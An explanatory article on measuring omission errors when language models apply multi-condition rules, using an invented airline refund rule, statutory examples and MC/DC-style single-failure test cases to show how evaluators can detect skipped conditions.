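# Measuring omission errors when language models apply rules with several conditions

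## What an omission error is and why it is easy to miss

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are increasingly used to apply rules. An airline may use one to decide whether a customer can cancel a booking, and an insurer may use one to decide whether a policy covers a claim. Such rules usually have several conditions. An omission error is a failure to check a condition that the rule requires, and it can lead to the wrong result. It differs from hallucination, the better-known fault in which a model writes something untrue, because an answer with an omission can be wrong even when every fact it states is correct.

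People make similar mistakes, and clinical researchers have names for two of them. Premature closure is settling on a conclusion before gathering or checking the information it needs. Satisfaction of search is missing an abnormality because another has already been found. Experiments are needed to determine how well either idea applies to language models.

### The refund rule

Take an invented rule. An airline refunds a delayed passenger if:

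1. the passenger claimed within 30 days;
2. the passenger bought the ticket from the airline;
3. the delay exceeded three hours;
4. the airline was responsible for the delay; and
5. the passenger accepted no voucher.

A woman books on the airline's website. Her flight leaves four hours and twenty minutes late because the airline has no crew for it, and at the gate she accepts a voucher for 50 euros. Twelve days later she asks for her money back. A model that has the rule and all of these facts might reply:

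> You qualify for a refund. You claimed 12 days after your flight, which is within the 30-day limit, and you booked directly with us. Your delay of 4 hours 20 minutes is over the three-hour threshold, and a crew shortage is our responsibility. We will return the fare to your original payment method.

The reply takes four conditions in order and judges each of them correctly. The fifth condition fails, and the reply contains nothing about it.

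| Condition | Fact in the case | Correct judgement | Judgement in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim within 30 days | Claimed on day 12 | Met | Met |
| Ticket bought from the airline | Booked on its website | Met | Met |
| Delay over three hours | 4 h 20 min | Met | Met |
| Airline responsible | No crew | Met | Met |
| No voucher accepted | Accepted 50 euros | Not met | None |

A condition is one requirement of a rule that a reader can judge met, not met or undecidable on the facts given. If the file held no information about vouchers, for example, condition 5 would be undecidable, and the model should ask before it approves anything. Rule application means deciding a case by judging each condition of a stated rule against the facts and combining the results. "Stated" means that the model is given the rule and need not recall it from training.

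Suppose instead that the reply had included the sentence "The 50 euros were a goodwill gesture, so they do not count as a voucher", but the airline's policy made no such exception. The passenger would get the same undeserved refund, but the error would be a misjudged condition rather than an omission, because the model considered the condition and decided it wrongly. A reminder to look for vouchers may fix an omission, but it will do little to help a model that is wrong about what a voucher is.

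A silent omission is one that the answer does not mention, so the answer looks complete. If the reply had ended with "I have not checked whether you accepted a voucher", condition 5 would still be unchecked, but a clerk reading the reply would know what to look up. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term, for a related problem in which correct items are missing from the answer keys and lists of acceptable answers that models write for grading other systems.

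### "All of", "any of" and "unless"

The refund rule is an "all of" rule, so the passenger gets the refund only if all five conditions are met. One failed condition is enough for a refusal, even if others are undecidable. Under an "any of" rule, one met condition is enough for an approval, but a refusal is safe only after checking every alternative.

If a model leaves one condition out of an "all of" rule but judges everything else correctly, the rule becomes easier to satisfy, so the only possible error is approving a case that should have been refused. Leaving an alternative out of an "any of" rule makes it harder to satisfy, so the only possible error is refusing a case that should have been approved. A test made up only of cases that deserve approval would therefore never catch a skipped condition in the refund rule.

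An "unless" clause states an exception that defeats an otherwise valid claim. Condition 5 could also read "unless the passenger accepted a voucher". Logically, this is another "all of" condition with a "not" in it, although drafters often put exceptions in a separate sentence.

Real policies mix the three forms. *PolicyGuard* (2026) breaks down the airline policy in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which models act as customer-service agents. A customer may cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason for cancelling. A separate provision blocks the cancellation if the customer has already flown any flight in the reservation. A model that sees a business-class ticket doesn't need to check the other three alternatives, but it still has to check whether the customer has flown.

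Test writers can skip conditions too. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test case based on an airline's two-part compensation rule. The passenger must want to change or cancel the booking, and must also be a silver or gold member, have travel insurance, or fly business class. In the test case, Mei Brown is a regular member whose business-class flight was delayed. The answer key, which contains the conditions and correct judgements used for grading, covers only her membership level and gives no compensation as the correct result. Her business-class ticket satisfies the second part of the rule, but refusing compensation is still defensible because she never clearly asked to change or cancel. GPT-5 gave the expected result in all four trials, but the result alone doesn't show whether it refused because that request was missing or because it checked only her membership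 level, as the key does. An agent that checked every alternative in the second part and offered compensation would have failed the test.

### Missing from the answer or missing from the decision

The text of an answer can mislead in the same way as its result. If a second passenger had the same delay but accepted no voucher, the reply quoted above would be correct, word for word. A reader couldn't tell from it whether the model checked for a voucher, found none and didn't mention it, or never checked at all.

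Conversely, a model can write "no voucher issue arises" as a stock phrase even though the voucher fact plays no part in its decision. A grader who only checks which conditions the text mentions therefore can't tell which ones affected the decision. To test whether the voucher fact did, an evaluator has to change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the result changes. If the result stays the same, the test doesn't show whether the model overlooked the voucher or registered it and failed to use it.

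This problem is common in medical benchmarks. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of clinical advice, the automatic grader often scored an action as omitted when the model's answer implied it without stating it. That may be the right way to count for a patient who follows the answer literally, but the score is weak evidence about what went into the model's decision.

### A second meaning of the term

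Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use "omission error" for a mistake by the person. In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka applied the term to people who fail to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. Following a wrong instruction from the aid is a commission error.

One of the report's experiments put 80 students through simulated flight tasks with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some students had only the instruments, and others also had an automated aid that announced events but stayed silent on six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students without it, even though the experimenters had warned them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were not. Across all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, responding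 correctly to about 89, against about 84 for the others. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), confirms that imperfect decision aids lead people to make both kinds of error, and that complacency about automation affects experts as well as novices and does not go away with simple practice.

The two meanings need to be distinguished because one kind of error can cause the other. When the model leaves out the voucher, it commits an omission error in the sense relevant to testing models. If a clerk then approves the refund because the reply did not warn of a problem, the clerk commits an omission error in Skitka's sense.

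### Why reviewers overlook omissions

A reviewer can check a false statement directly. If the reply had put the delay at six hours, a clerk could compare that figure with the flight record. But nothing in the reply shows that the voucher is missing, so the clerk will notice only by going back to the rule and checking whether the reply dealt with each condition, which amounts to doing the task again.

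Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how much this affects automatic reviewers. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one correct note and one with a single error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. A second language model, the "judge", scored each note against the transcript of the consultation. They measured how often the flawed note scored lower than the correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. When judges saw one note at a time, as in ordinary use, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than correct notes. The paper's explanation is that "an omission leaves no text to point at", so a judge asked whether anything is missing has nothing to verify.

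Chen and colleagues found the same imbalance in a different task. Models reviewing an answer key detected wrongly included items six to seven times more often than missing ones. After false alarms on faultless keys were subtracted, detection was 0.30 for wrong inclusions and 0.09 for omissions, and the uncertainty around the second figure reaches zero. In a production system with 43,227 scored items, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions in model-written keys by ten to one. However, most of their experiments used models that answer without reasoning first. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5.1 became nearly as good at listing the members of sets defined by a compact rule as at judging them one by one. A reasoning model with a short rule like the refund rule may well do better than these figures suggest.

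Whether people miss omissions as easily is less clear. Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence that they do. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* summarizes it as a tendency to rely on the information presented, although an explicit cue that something may be missing helps. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, argue that people rarely ask what information they lack and so assume they have enough. They tested the idea in a preregistered study with 1,261 participants, some of whom received only about half of the facts about a hypothetical situation. However, Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The results may differ because those physicians were looking for errors and knew what a clinical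 note should contain. A passenger who reads a refund decision usually does not know the rule.

### How common omissions are, and how little attention they get

Researchers on language models have written far more about hallucination than about omission. In February 2026 Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, reported a quick search of the 2025 papers from two leading conferences on language processing. For the meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), "hallucination" brought up 96 papers and "omission" none. For EMNLP, the figures were 64 and 1. An archive of ACL papers from early 2024 had shown a ratio of only about five hallucination papers to one omission paper, so the gap seems to have widened. However, a keyword search misses work that calls the same problem incompleteness or low recall, and the papers by Fox and by Chen show that the subject drew more interest in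 2026.

Reiter suspects that omissions are neglected because they are harder to evaluate. An evaluator can find hallucinations by splitting a text into claims and checking each one, but finding omissions first requires a list of what the text should have contained. For most kinds of writing, making that list takes an expert. Omissions are easier to find in rule application because the rule itself supplies most of the list.

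Where researchers have counted both kinds of error, omissions are often more common. In three audits of AI-written clinical notes, compiled by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports rates of 13.2% for omissions and 6.5% for hallucinations in model responses to mental-health questions, with more omissions when the person's message was long or very distressed. In law, the reviewers for *PLawBench* (2026) examined 200 low-scoring case analyses and found key facts and core statutory provisions missing across models. Because they chose analyses with low scores, their finding describes poor answers and can't be used to estimate how often omissions occur in general.

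*First, do NOHARM*, which Wu and colleagues posted in December 2025 and have since revised, gives the fullest account of the consequences. The team started from 4,356 questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care and selected 100, ten from each of ten specialties. They altered details to protect the patients, then added ten variants of each case with changes that should not affect the advice, for 1,100 tasks in total. Several models proposed suitable and unsuitable actions for each case, and the team merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an option that scored 7 or more counted as a harm of omission, and recommending one that scored 3 or less counted as a harm of commission. A harm counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

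The team tested 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. (Reiter's post quotes 23% and 76%, from an earlier version.) The team stresses that these are scores against a rubric and do not estimate how often real patients come to harm. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. Recommending nothing produced more potential harm than any of the language models, and under this scoring that harm can come only from omissions.

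Medical advice involves more than applying rules. The doctor's question does not list the actions that a good answer should contain, so the model may omit an action because it lacks the relevant knowledge, gives the action low priority or keeps the answer short. In the refund case, the model is given all five conditions, so missing knowledge cannot explain an omission. The 80% figure is good evidence that omissions can account for most serious errors in an open-ended task, but it cannot be used as an omission rate for stated rules.

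## Listing the conditions and writing the answer key

An answer key starts as a list of the rule's conditions, which an evaluator should write before testing any model on a case. If the list lacks a condition, the evaluator won't count answers that skip it as omissions.

### From a written rule to a list

The evaluator works through the rule in five steps:

1. Split joined requirements, so that a reader can judge each entry on its own. "Bought the ticket from the airline and claimed within 30 days" contains two conditions.
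2. Mark every "and", "or" and "unless", and note which entries it connects.
3. Bring in definitions and cross-references, including those in other documents.
4. State each threshold in full: the unit, the starting point, and whether the boundary itself counts.
5. Record the conditions that experts apply although the rule does not state them.

The evaluator copies the source wording beside each entry, then rereads the rule and crosses off every phrase that the list accounts for. Any phrase left over may be a missed condition. In *ANNOTARES* (2026), a dataset of German statutes, only about 13% of the text belongs to neither a condition nor a legal consequence. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), which uses language models to extract rules from instructions and policies, includes a similar check. The models first copy out the relevant passages word for word, and at the end an ordinary program looks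 for rules without a source and for gaps in coverage.

The refund rule has five numbered conditions, all of which must hold, but the later steps still turn up gaps. Condition 1 allows 30 days without specifying whether they run from the flight or the booking. Condition 3 does not specify whether the delay is measured at departure or arrival, and the two can give different results because a flight that leaves 3 hours 10 minutes late may land less than three hours late. A delay of exactly three hours fails, because the rule requires more than three.

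Condition 4 needs a definition of "responsible", and definitions change. A new US rule lists ten disruptions that will no longer count as the airline's fault, according to Marketplace's *If your next flight gets delayed or canceled, compensation could look different* (2026). *10 Types of Flight Delays That Your Airline Will No Longer Be* (Baskas, 2026) reports that the ten include unscheduled maintenance. The change takes effect on February 1, 2027, and concerns meals and hotel rooms rather than refunds. But if an airline's refund policy borrowed the federal definition, the same maintenance delay could qualify for a refund in January 2027 but not in March. The answer key therefore needs a date for every definition it uses.

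Condition 5 needs an expert to interpret it. Read literally, it would make a passenger lose the whole fare for accepting a meal voucher, but the airline's staff may well apply it only to travel vouchers. They may also refuse anyone who has already recovered the fare from a card company, which the rule doesn't mention. An evaluator who wants to test such unwritten conditions should add them to the text that the model receives. Otherwise, a model that fails to apply them lacks knowledge, and counting that as an omission error would mix two kinds of failure in one measure.

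### A real provision

Statutes are harder. A short example is 49 U.S.C. § 42305, *Refunds for cancelled or significantly delayed or changed flights*, which Congress enacted in May 2024. Subsection (a) states the main duty in one sentence, but three of its terms depend on other subsections.

| Entry | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A | The passenger holds a nonrefundable ticket | (a) |
| B | The flight is a scheduled one to, from or within the United States | (a) |
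| C1 | The carrier cancelled the flight | (a) |
| C2 | The flight was significantly delayed or changed, which includes arriving at least 3 hours late (domestic) or 6 hours late (international) | (a), (d) |
| D | The passenger did not take the delayed or changed flight or accept rebooking | (a)(1) |
| E | The passenger did not accept a voucher, credit or other compensation offered under (c) | (a)(2), (c) |
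| F | The passenger requested a refund or counts as having requested one | (a), (f) |

The carrier owes a refund if A and B and (C1 or C2) and D and E and F.

The "and" between D and E is an interpretation, because the statute gives the refund to a passenger who "chooses not to" do the first thing "or" the second. The better reading requires both refusals. If either were enough, a passenger who took the delayed flight and turned down a voucher would get the whole fare back, which is implausible, and subsection (c) describes the voucher as an alternative to a refund. The Transportation Department's summary in the Federal Register (2024) keeps the same "or", so an evaluator who copied the connecting words would join D and E incorrectly.

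The cross-references can also reverse a result. Under subsection (c), an offer of a voucher must include clear notice of the right to a full refund, and the voucher must stay valid for at least five years. If a gate agent hands out credits that expire in a year, a passenger who takes one has not accepted an offer under (c), according to the statute's wording, so entry E is still met. Subsection (f) treats some passengers as having requested a refund when they did nothing, for example when they ignored an offer of a later flight and it left without them.

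The threshold in C2 differs from the one in the refund rule. It is based on arrival time, and a domestic delay of exactly three hours meets it. These figures are a statutory minimum, so a key should also record any stricter standard that applies. Before there was a common definition, airlines differed on when passengers were entitled to a refund, according to the Federal Register's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024).

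The list has no entry for the airline's responsibility because the statute does not require it. A model might add that condition anyway and refuse a passenger whose flight was delayed by a storm. The key should leave room to record this error separately, since it is the opposite of an omission.

### How finely to split

The number of omissions in an answer depends on how the evaluator divided the rule. The reply in the refund case skipped the voucher, which is one condition out of five, or 20%. For the same reply, an evaluator who merged conditions 1 and 2 into "valid claim" and conditions 3 and 4 into "qualifying delay" would count one omission out of three, or 33%. Another might split condition 5 into vouchers, credits and other compensation and count three out of seven, or 43%.

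Coarse entries can also hide omissions. If "qualifying delay" is one entry, an answer that gives the length of the delay but ignores its cause will seem to have dealt with it. A workable rule is to split an entry wherever the facts of a case could meet one part and fail the other, and only there. When in doubt, a finer list is safer, because an evaluator can merge entries later. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) give the same advice in *Encoding legislation* to people who turn statutes into computer code. In one of their examples, a coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The evaluator should settle the list before running any model and publish it alongside the omission rate.

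### Two lists, made independently

One person can easily overlook a condition, so two people should each make a list before seeing the other's. Their lists may look very different at first. Witt and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to encode the same four exceptions in Australia's Copyright Act, working alone. The assistants defined 60, 47 and 106 terms. For each pair of assistants, the team divided the number of terms they shared by the average length of their lists. The overlap averaged 4.27%.

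In the second week, the assistants spent two hours agreeing on key terms before separately encoding three other provisions, and the overlap was 57.64%. Much of the remaining disagreement was about names, because a program compared the terms as text strings. After the team tidied the wording, the overlap was 39.62% for the first week and 84.86% for the second. Complete rules matched less often. Even after tidying, only 38.72% matched in the second week. Because the experiment involved three people and different provisions each week, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the meeting.

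Before two people separately list a rule's conditions, they should probably agree on how to name the conditions and how finely to split them. They should practise on a different rule, because any condition of the test rule they overlook while working together will be missing from both lists.

To settle differences, they can follow the order that Witt and colleagues recommend for Australian statutes: start with the text, then consider its context and definitions, its purpose and, if needed, further rules of interpretation, and finally return to the text. If they still disagree, the evaluator should mark the condition as disputed in the key and avoid test cases whose answers depend on it.

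Comparing the lists entry by entry is slow and can miss differences in logic. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) instead compare the decisions that two lists produce. They treat each list as a formula whose entries are true or false, then use a solver, a program that searches for combinations of values, to find every combination on which the formulas disagree. The seven entries for section 42305 give 128 combinations, few enough to check in a spreadsheet. The two readings of "or" give different results in only six of them, so a few arbitrary test cases could easily miss the difference.

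### Whether a model can write the list

Asking a language model to list the conditions would save a lot of work. The most detailed evidence on whether this is safe comes from *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, in which Chen and colleagues compared two tasks. In the judging task, a model saw one candidate at a time and said whether it belonged to a set. In the listing task, the same model had to produce the whole set.

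They scored both tasks with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of listed items that belong to the set, and recall is the share of the set's members that appear on the list. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (correct items listed) / (items listed + items in the true set)

A list with four of the five refund conditions and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of about 0.89. A list can therefore omit a condition and still get a score that sounds high.

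The team chose problems whose answers it could compute or look up, so that it would not need one model to grade another. In the first group of problems, the team gave the model 15 English words and a simple property, such as ending in "s". The second group used numbers instead of words. In the third, the model had to write tests that would accept correct programs and reject faulty ones, and the team ran those tests on programs that a stricter set of tests had already sorted. In the fourth, the model had to supply words with a given meaning, and the team used WordNet, a lexical database, as the reference. Scores for this last group are less reliable because WordNet lacks some synonyms.

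| Problem | Model | Judging F1 | Listing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a property | Qwen2.5, four sizes | 0.60–0.77 | 0.26–0.48 |
| Numbers with a property | Qwen2.5, four sizes | 0.94–1.00 | 0.66–0.79 |
| Tests for programs | Qwen2.5, four sizes | 0.74–0.90 | 0.31–0.59 |
| Words with a meaning | Qwen2.5, four sizes | 0.33–0.79 | 0.15–0.25 |
| Words with a property, no reasoning | GPT-5.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
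| Words with a property, no reasoning | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Words with a property, reasoning | GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Words with a property, reasoning | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Larger Qwen models produced better word lists, but the gap between the tasks settled at about 0.29. Part of the gap came from the format, since F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.13 at the three sizes tested when the model had to mark every word true or false. Even then, F1 remained well below the judging score.

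Asking for a program worked much better. When the three smaller Qwen models wrote a short Python function to test for the property, and a computer ran it on the 15 words, F1 was between 0.98 and 1.00. The models could express the rule but could not reliably apply it in one pass. Reasoning probably helps because it lets a model apply the rule to each word in turn, as the program does. Reasoning was less dependable for program tests, where no compact rule generates the right answers. The gap for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 0.27 to 0.10, but GPT-5.1 did not improve.

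To test whether a model could repair a faulty list, the team also took correct WordNet keys and either removed two members or added two wrong ones. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the additions but only 10% and 15% of the omissions. The 72-billion-parameter model recovered 37.5% of the missing words, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for every key that was already complete. Pooling ten lists from one model and having it judge each entry did not consistently improve results, partly because the pool contained at most 55% of the true members.

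Evidence from actual use also suggests that omissions are more common than wrong inclusions, but it is weaker. The 43,227 scored items came from a school-assessment system. Among 2,586 failures on fill-in questions, an automated evaluator attributed 316 to omissions in the key and 33 to wrong inclusions, so the ten-to-one ratio is based on a small part of the items. When the team reran the evaluator on items it had marked as failures, it confirmed only 25% of its verdicts on fill-in questions. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the ratio as an indication of which error is more common, not as a measured rate.

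Training on faulty keys also makes models less accurate. On number problems, a small model rewarded using a model-written key ended up 1.9 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the exact key. On synonyms the gap was 18.5 points, but WordNet was both the better key and the final test, which favoured the model trained on it.

Listing the conditions of a rule differs slightly from listing the members of a set. When the whole rule is in the prompt, the task is most like writing the program, and a current model should be able to list the five refund conditions. When conditions come from definitions in other documents or the unwritten habits of experts, the task is more like writing program tests, because the model has to work out requirements that nobody has stated.

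Even a fully stated rule can be hard to break into conditions if its logic is complicated. Chen's program-writing task used one simple property at a time, but Vernie and Grabmair had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or". About half of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare gave different results for at least one combination of facts. Some of these differences reflected real legal disputes. For example, the models split four to four on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for the police, and legal commentators disagree about the same clause. Other differences were mistakes, as when Kimi K2.5 joined two conditions in a rule on unfair contract terms with "and", although either was enough. The models saw only the text of each article, without definitions elsewhere or official guidance, which may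 explain part of the disagreement.

Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that a tree is correct either. In the same contract rule, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both mistook one way of meeting a definition for the whole definition, so comparing their trees could not have revealed the error.

### Building and testing the key

These results favour having people write their own lists first rather than review a model's draft. Once the two people have settled their list, a model with reasoning enabled can write the rule as a program, using the full text and all the definitions. The evaluator then compares the program's decisions with those that follow from the human list, for every combination of conditions, and checks each difference against the rule. This is a better use of the model than asking it whether the list is complete.

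For each test case, the evaluator then writes down the correct result and whether each condition is met. For the woman with the 50-euro voucher, the key lists four conditions as met, one as not met, and refusal as the correct result.

Before using the key, the evaluator should try it on cases whose results are already certain. Chen and colleagues did this with the model-written program tests, discarding any set that rejected a program known to be correct. This reduced wrong rejections from a range of 58% to 95% to about 5% or less, though only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. Their check worked because the faulty tests were too strict. A list that lacks one of the refund conditions is too lenient, so the evaluator needs cases that the airline should certainly refuse, including at least one for each condition.

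## Choosing cases in which a skipped condition changes the answer

A model that never checks whether the passenger accepted a voucher will still decide most refund cases correctly, because many passengers don't accept one and many claims fail for another reason. If an evaluator picks cases at random and counts correct decisions, that model can score above 90%.

### How often a skip changes the result

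Assume that each of the five refund conditions has an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others. The model ignores condition 5 and judges the other four correctly. There are three possibilities:

1. At least one of the first four conditions fails. The model refuses, which is correct with or without a voucher.
2. The first four are met and the passenger accepted no voucher. The model approves, which is also correct.
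3. The first four are met and the passenger accepted a voucher. The model approves a claim that it should have refused.

Only the third is an error. The first four conditions are all met with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4096, and the fifth fails with probability 0.2. Multiplying the two gives 0.0819, so the model is wrong in 8.2% of cases and scores 91.8%. For a rule with n conditions, each met with probability p, the general formula is:

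Probability that skipping one condition changes the result = (1 − p) × p^(n−1)

Software testers call this effect masking. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) defines a condition as masked if changing it alone leaves the decision the same. In the refund rule, a late claim masks the voucher condition, because the airline refuses either way.

For five conditions, the formula gives at most 8.2%. The maximum occurs at p = (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 when n is 5. If conditions fail less often, fewer cases contain a failure that the model could miss. If they fail more often, another condition usually fails too, so missing one doesn't change the answer.

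| Conditions | Chance that each is met | Cases in which one skip changes the result | Score of a model that always skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 4.1% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.9% | 96.1% |

Balancing the test between approvals and refusals makes the problem slightly worse. With p at 0.8, all five conditions are met in 32.8% of random cases, so 67.2% are refusals. The voucher is the only reason for refusal in 0.0819 / 0.6723 = 12.2% of those. If refusals make up half the test, the skip changes the result in half of 12.2%, or 6.1% of all cases, and the model scores 93.9%. The score rises because the evaluator has replaced some refusals with approvals, and skipping a condition in an "all of" rule never changes the result when the correct answer is approval.

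Real conditions are neither equally likely nor independent. If only one passenger in 50 accepts a voucher and each of the other conditions is still met in 80% of cases, skipping the voucher condition changes the result in 0.8% of cases. But an airline may offer vouchers mainly after long delays that are its own fault, so the voucher would decide more claims than the formula predicts. An evaluator with real case files can count how often each condition alone decides the result.

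### One failure at a time

In an "all of" rule, a condition decides the result only when all the others are met. The evaluator therefore needs one case that meets every condition and, for each condition, a single-failure case that fails only that condition. For a rule with n conditions, these n + 1 versions of one scenario form a case set.

The refund rule needs six cases. The first is the earlier story of the woman with the 50-euro voucher, except that she declines it. Her flight now both leaves and lands 4 hours 20 minutes late, and the voucher is for travel, to avoid disputes about the rule's wording. Each of the other five cases changes one fact from the first, shown in bold below.

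| Case | Claim made | Ticket bought from | Delay | Cause | Voucher | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 12 | Airline's website | 4 h 20 min | No crew | Declined | Refund |
| 2 | **Day 45** | Airline's website | 4 h 20 min | No crew | Declined | Refuse |
| 3 | Day 12 | **Travel agency** | 4 h 20 min | No crew | Declined | Refuse |
| 4 | Day 12 | Airline's website | **2 h 20 min** | No crew | Declined | Refuse |
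| 5 | Day 12 | Airline's website | 4 h 20 min | **Storm** | Declined | Refuse |
| 6 | Day 12 | Airline's website | 4 h 20 min | No crew | **Accepted** | Refuse |

A model that ignores vouchers gets the first five cases right and wrongly approves case 6. The error suggests a problem with condition 5, although this result alone doesn't show whether the model skipped the condition or misjudged it.

Each failing fact should clearly fail one condition and leave the others clearly met. A delay of 2 hours 20 minutes clearly fails condition 3, but a flight that left on time would also put condition 4 in doubt, because there would be no delay for the airline to be responsible for. People could also disagree about whether "a storm left the crew stranded in Madrid" fails condition 4. A version that leaves out the voucher fact instead tests whether the model asks before it decides.

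### The software standard behind the method

Programmers also sometimes leave out one of the conditions a program should check. Kuhn (1998), in *Fault Classes and Error Detection in Specification Based Testing*, calls this a missing condition fault and counts the failure to check preconditions among the most common programming errors. Kuhn cites a study of bug reports posted to Usenet discussion groups, in which about half of the faults were omissions. A test can reveal such a fault only if the correct and faulty rules give different results on it. When the refund rule is missing condition 5, case 6 is the only one of the 32 possible combinations for which the results differ.

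Aviation has a standard way of finding these tests, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A tester must show that each condition independently affects the result by "varying just that condition while holding fixed all other possible conditions" (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, NASA, 2001). The American guidance document DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software, and Kvalsvik reports that the car industry's ISO 26262 standard also calls for it.

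The guide also explains why weaker standards fail. One requires only that the tests produce both results and that every condition be true at least once and false at least once. An evaluator could satisfy it for the refund rule with two cases, one claim that meets every condition and one that meets none. A model that checks only the claim date would pass both.

At the other extreme, a tester could try every combination. Five conditions have 32 combinations, which is manageable, but each added condition doubles the number. Hayhurst and colleagues report that software from five airborne systems contained two expressions with 36 or more conditions. Thirty-six conditions have about 69 billion combinations, which would take almost 22 years to test at 100 a second. MC/DC usually needs only n + 1 tests for n conditions. For conditions joined by "and", the guide draws on Chilenski and Miller's *Applicability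 of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994) and lists the same cases as above: all conditions true, then each one false in turn.

The method also works for rules in ordinary language. In its software handbook, NASA advises engineers to rewrite a requirement that combines several conditions if they can. If they can't, it advises them to test every combination or, where that is impractical, to use MC/DC.

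A conventional program normally gives the same result each time, but a language model may check for vouchers on one run and not on the next, so the evaluator should run each case several times. The evaluator should also use the stricter form of MC/DC and change only one fact between tests. Another form allows masked conditions to vary as well because they can't affect a program's decision, but any change in the text might affect a model's answer.

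Thresholds need separate cases. For a program that should respond above 2,500 feet, the NASA guide recommends testing 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501, because values far from the boundary would not reveal a wrong limit. The equivalents for condition 3 are delays of 2:59, 3:00 and 3:01. These should stay outside the main case set, because a model that approves a delay of exactly three hours has probably misapplied the condition rather than skipped it.

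### "Any of" rules and exceptions

In an "any of" rule, an alternative decides the result only when all the others are unmet. The evaluator therefore needs one case in which no alternative is met and, for each alternative, one case in which only that alternative is met. If a customer qualifies in two ways, a model can ignore either one and still give the correct result.

The airline policy in τ²-bench combines both patterns. A customer may cancel if any of four conditions is met, unless they have already flown part of the booking. Counting that exception, the rule has five conditions and six cases.

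| Case | Booked | Airline cancelled | Class | Insurance covers the reason | Already flown | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days ago | No | Economy | No | No | Refuse |
| 2 | **10 hours ago** | No | Economy | No | No | Cancel |
| 3 | 5 days ago | **Yes** | Economy | No | No | Cancel |
| 4 | 5 days ago | No | **Business** | No | No | Cancel |
| 5 | 5 days ago | No | Economy | **Yes** | No | Cancel |
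| 6 | 5 days ago | No | **Business** | No | **Yes** | Refuse |

Cases 2 to 5 each differ from case 1 in one fact. Case 6 differs from case 4 in one fact, and together they test whether the model checks for flights already taken. A partly flown economy booking with no other ground for cancelling would not test this, because the answer would be a refusal even if no flights had been taken.

When a rule mixes "and" with "or", random selection is especially likely to miss pairs of cases that differ in only one condition and have different answers. Kuhn works through the rule "A and (B or C)", which has eight combinations of true and false conditions. Three pairs show the effect of A, but only one shows the effect of B and only one shows the effect of C.

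To test an "unless" clause, the evaluator likewise needs a case in which the exception changes the answer. Suppose the airline accepts late claims from passengers who were in hospital. A passenger who was in hospital but claimed on day 12 doesn't need the exception, so the case can't show whether the model applied it. The useful case is a hospital patient who claimed on day 45, compared with case 2 of the refund set, in which a healthy passenger did the same. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark in which models enforce written policies, requires in its validation list that each exception override a rule that the conversation violates.

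Evaluators can automate much of this work. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes 663 tasks for customer-service agents in five fields, including banking and healthcare. The researchers switched single conditions between met and unmet, used language models to write matching customer records, and used an ordinary program to determine the correct decision. Some conditions were joined by "and" or "or", and others had to be checked in a fixed order. Because an agent could guess the correct decision, it passed only if it also made the required look-ups before acting. Evaluators who test agents should also record look-ups, since an agent that never opens the voucher record can't have checked it.

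### Models that always give the same answer

A model that refuses every claim gets five of the six refund cases right, or 83.3%. A model that applies four conditions perfectly but ignores the one about vouchers gets the same score.

Adding approvals removes this advantage. A good way to choose them is to change the same facts as in the single-failure cases while keeping every condition met:

- she claims on day 28;
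- she buys the ticket at the airline's airport desk;
- the delay is 3 hours 40 minutes;
- the flight is late because the airline scheduled its crew for the wrong day;
- her brother accepts a voucher for his own ticket, and she declines hers.

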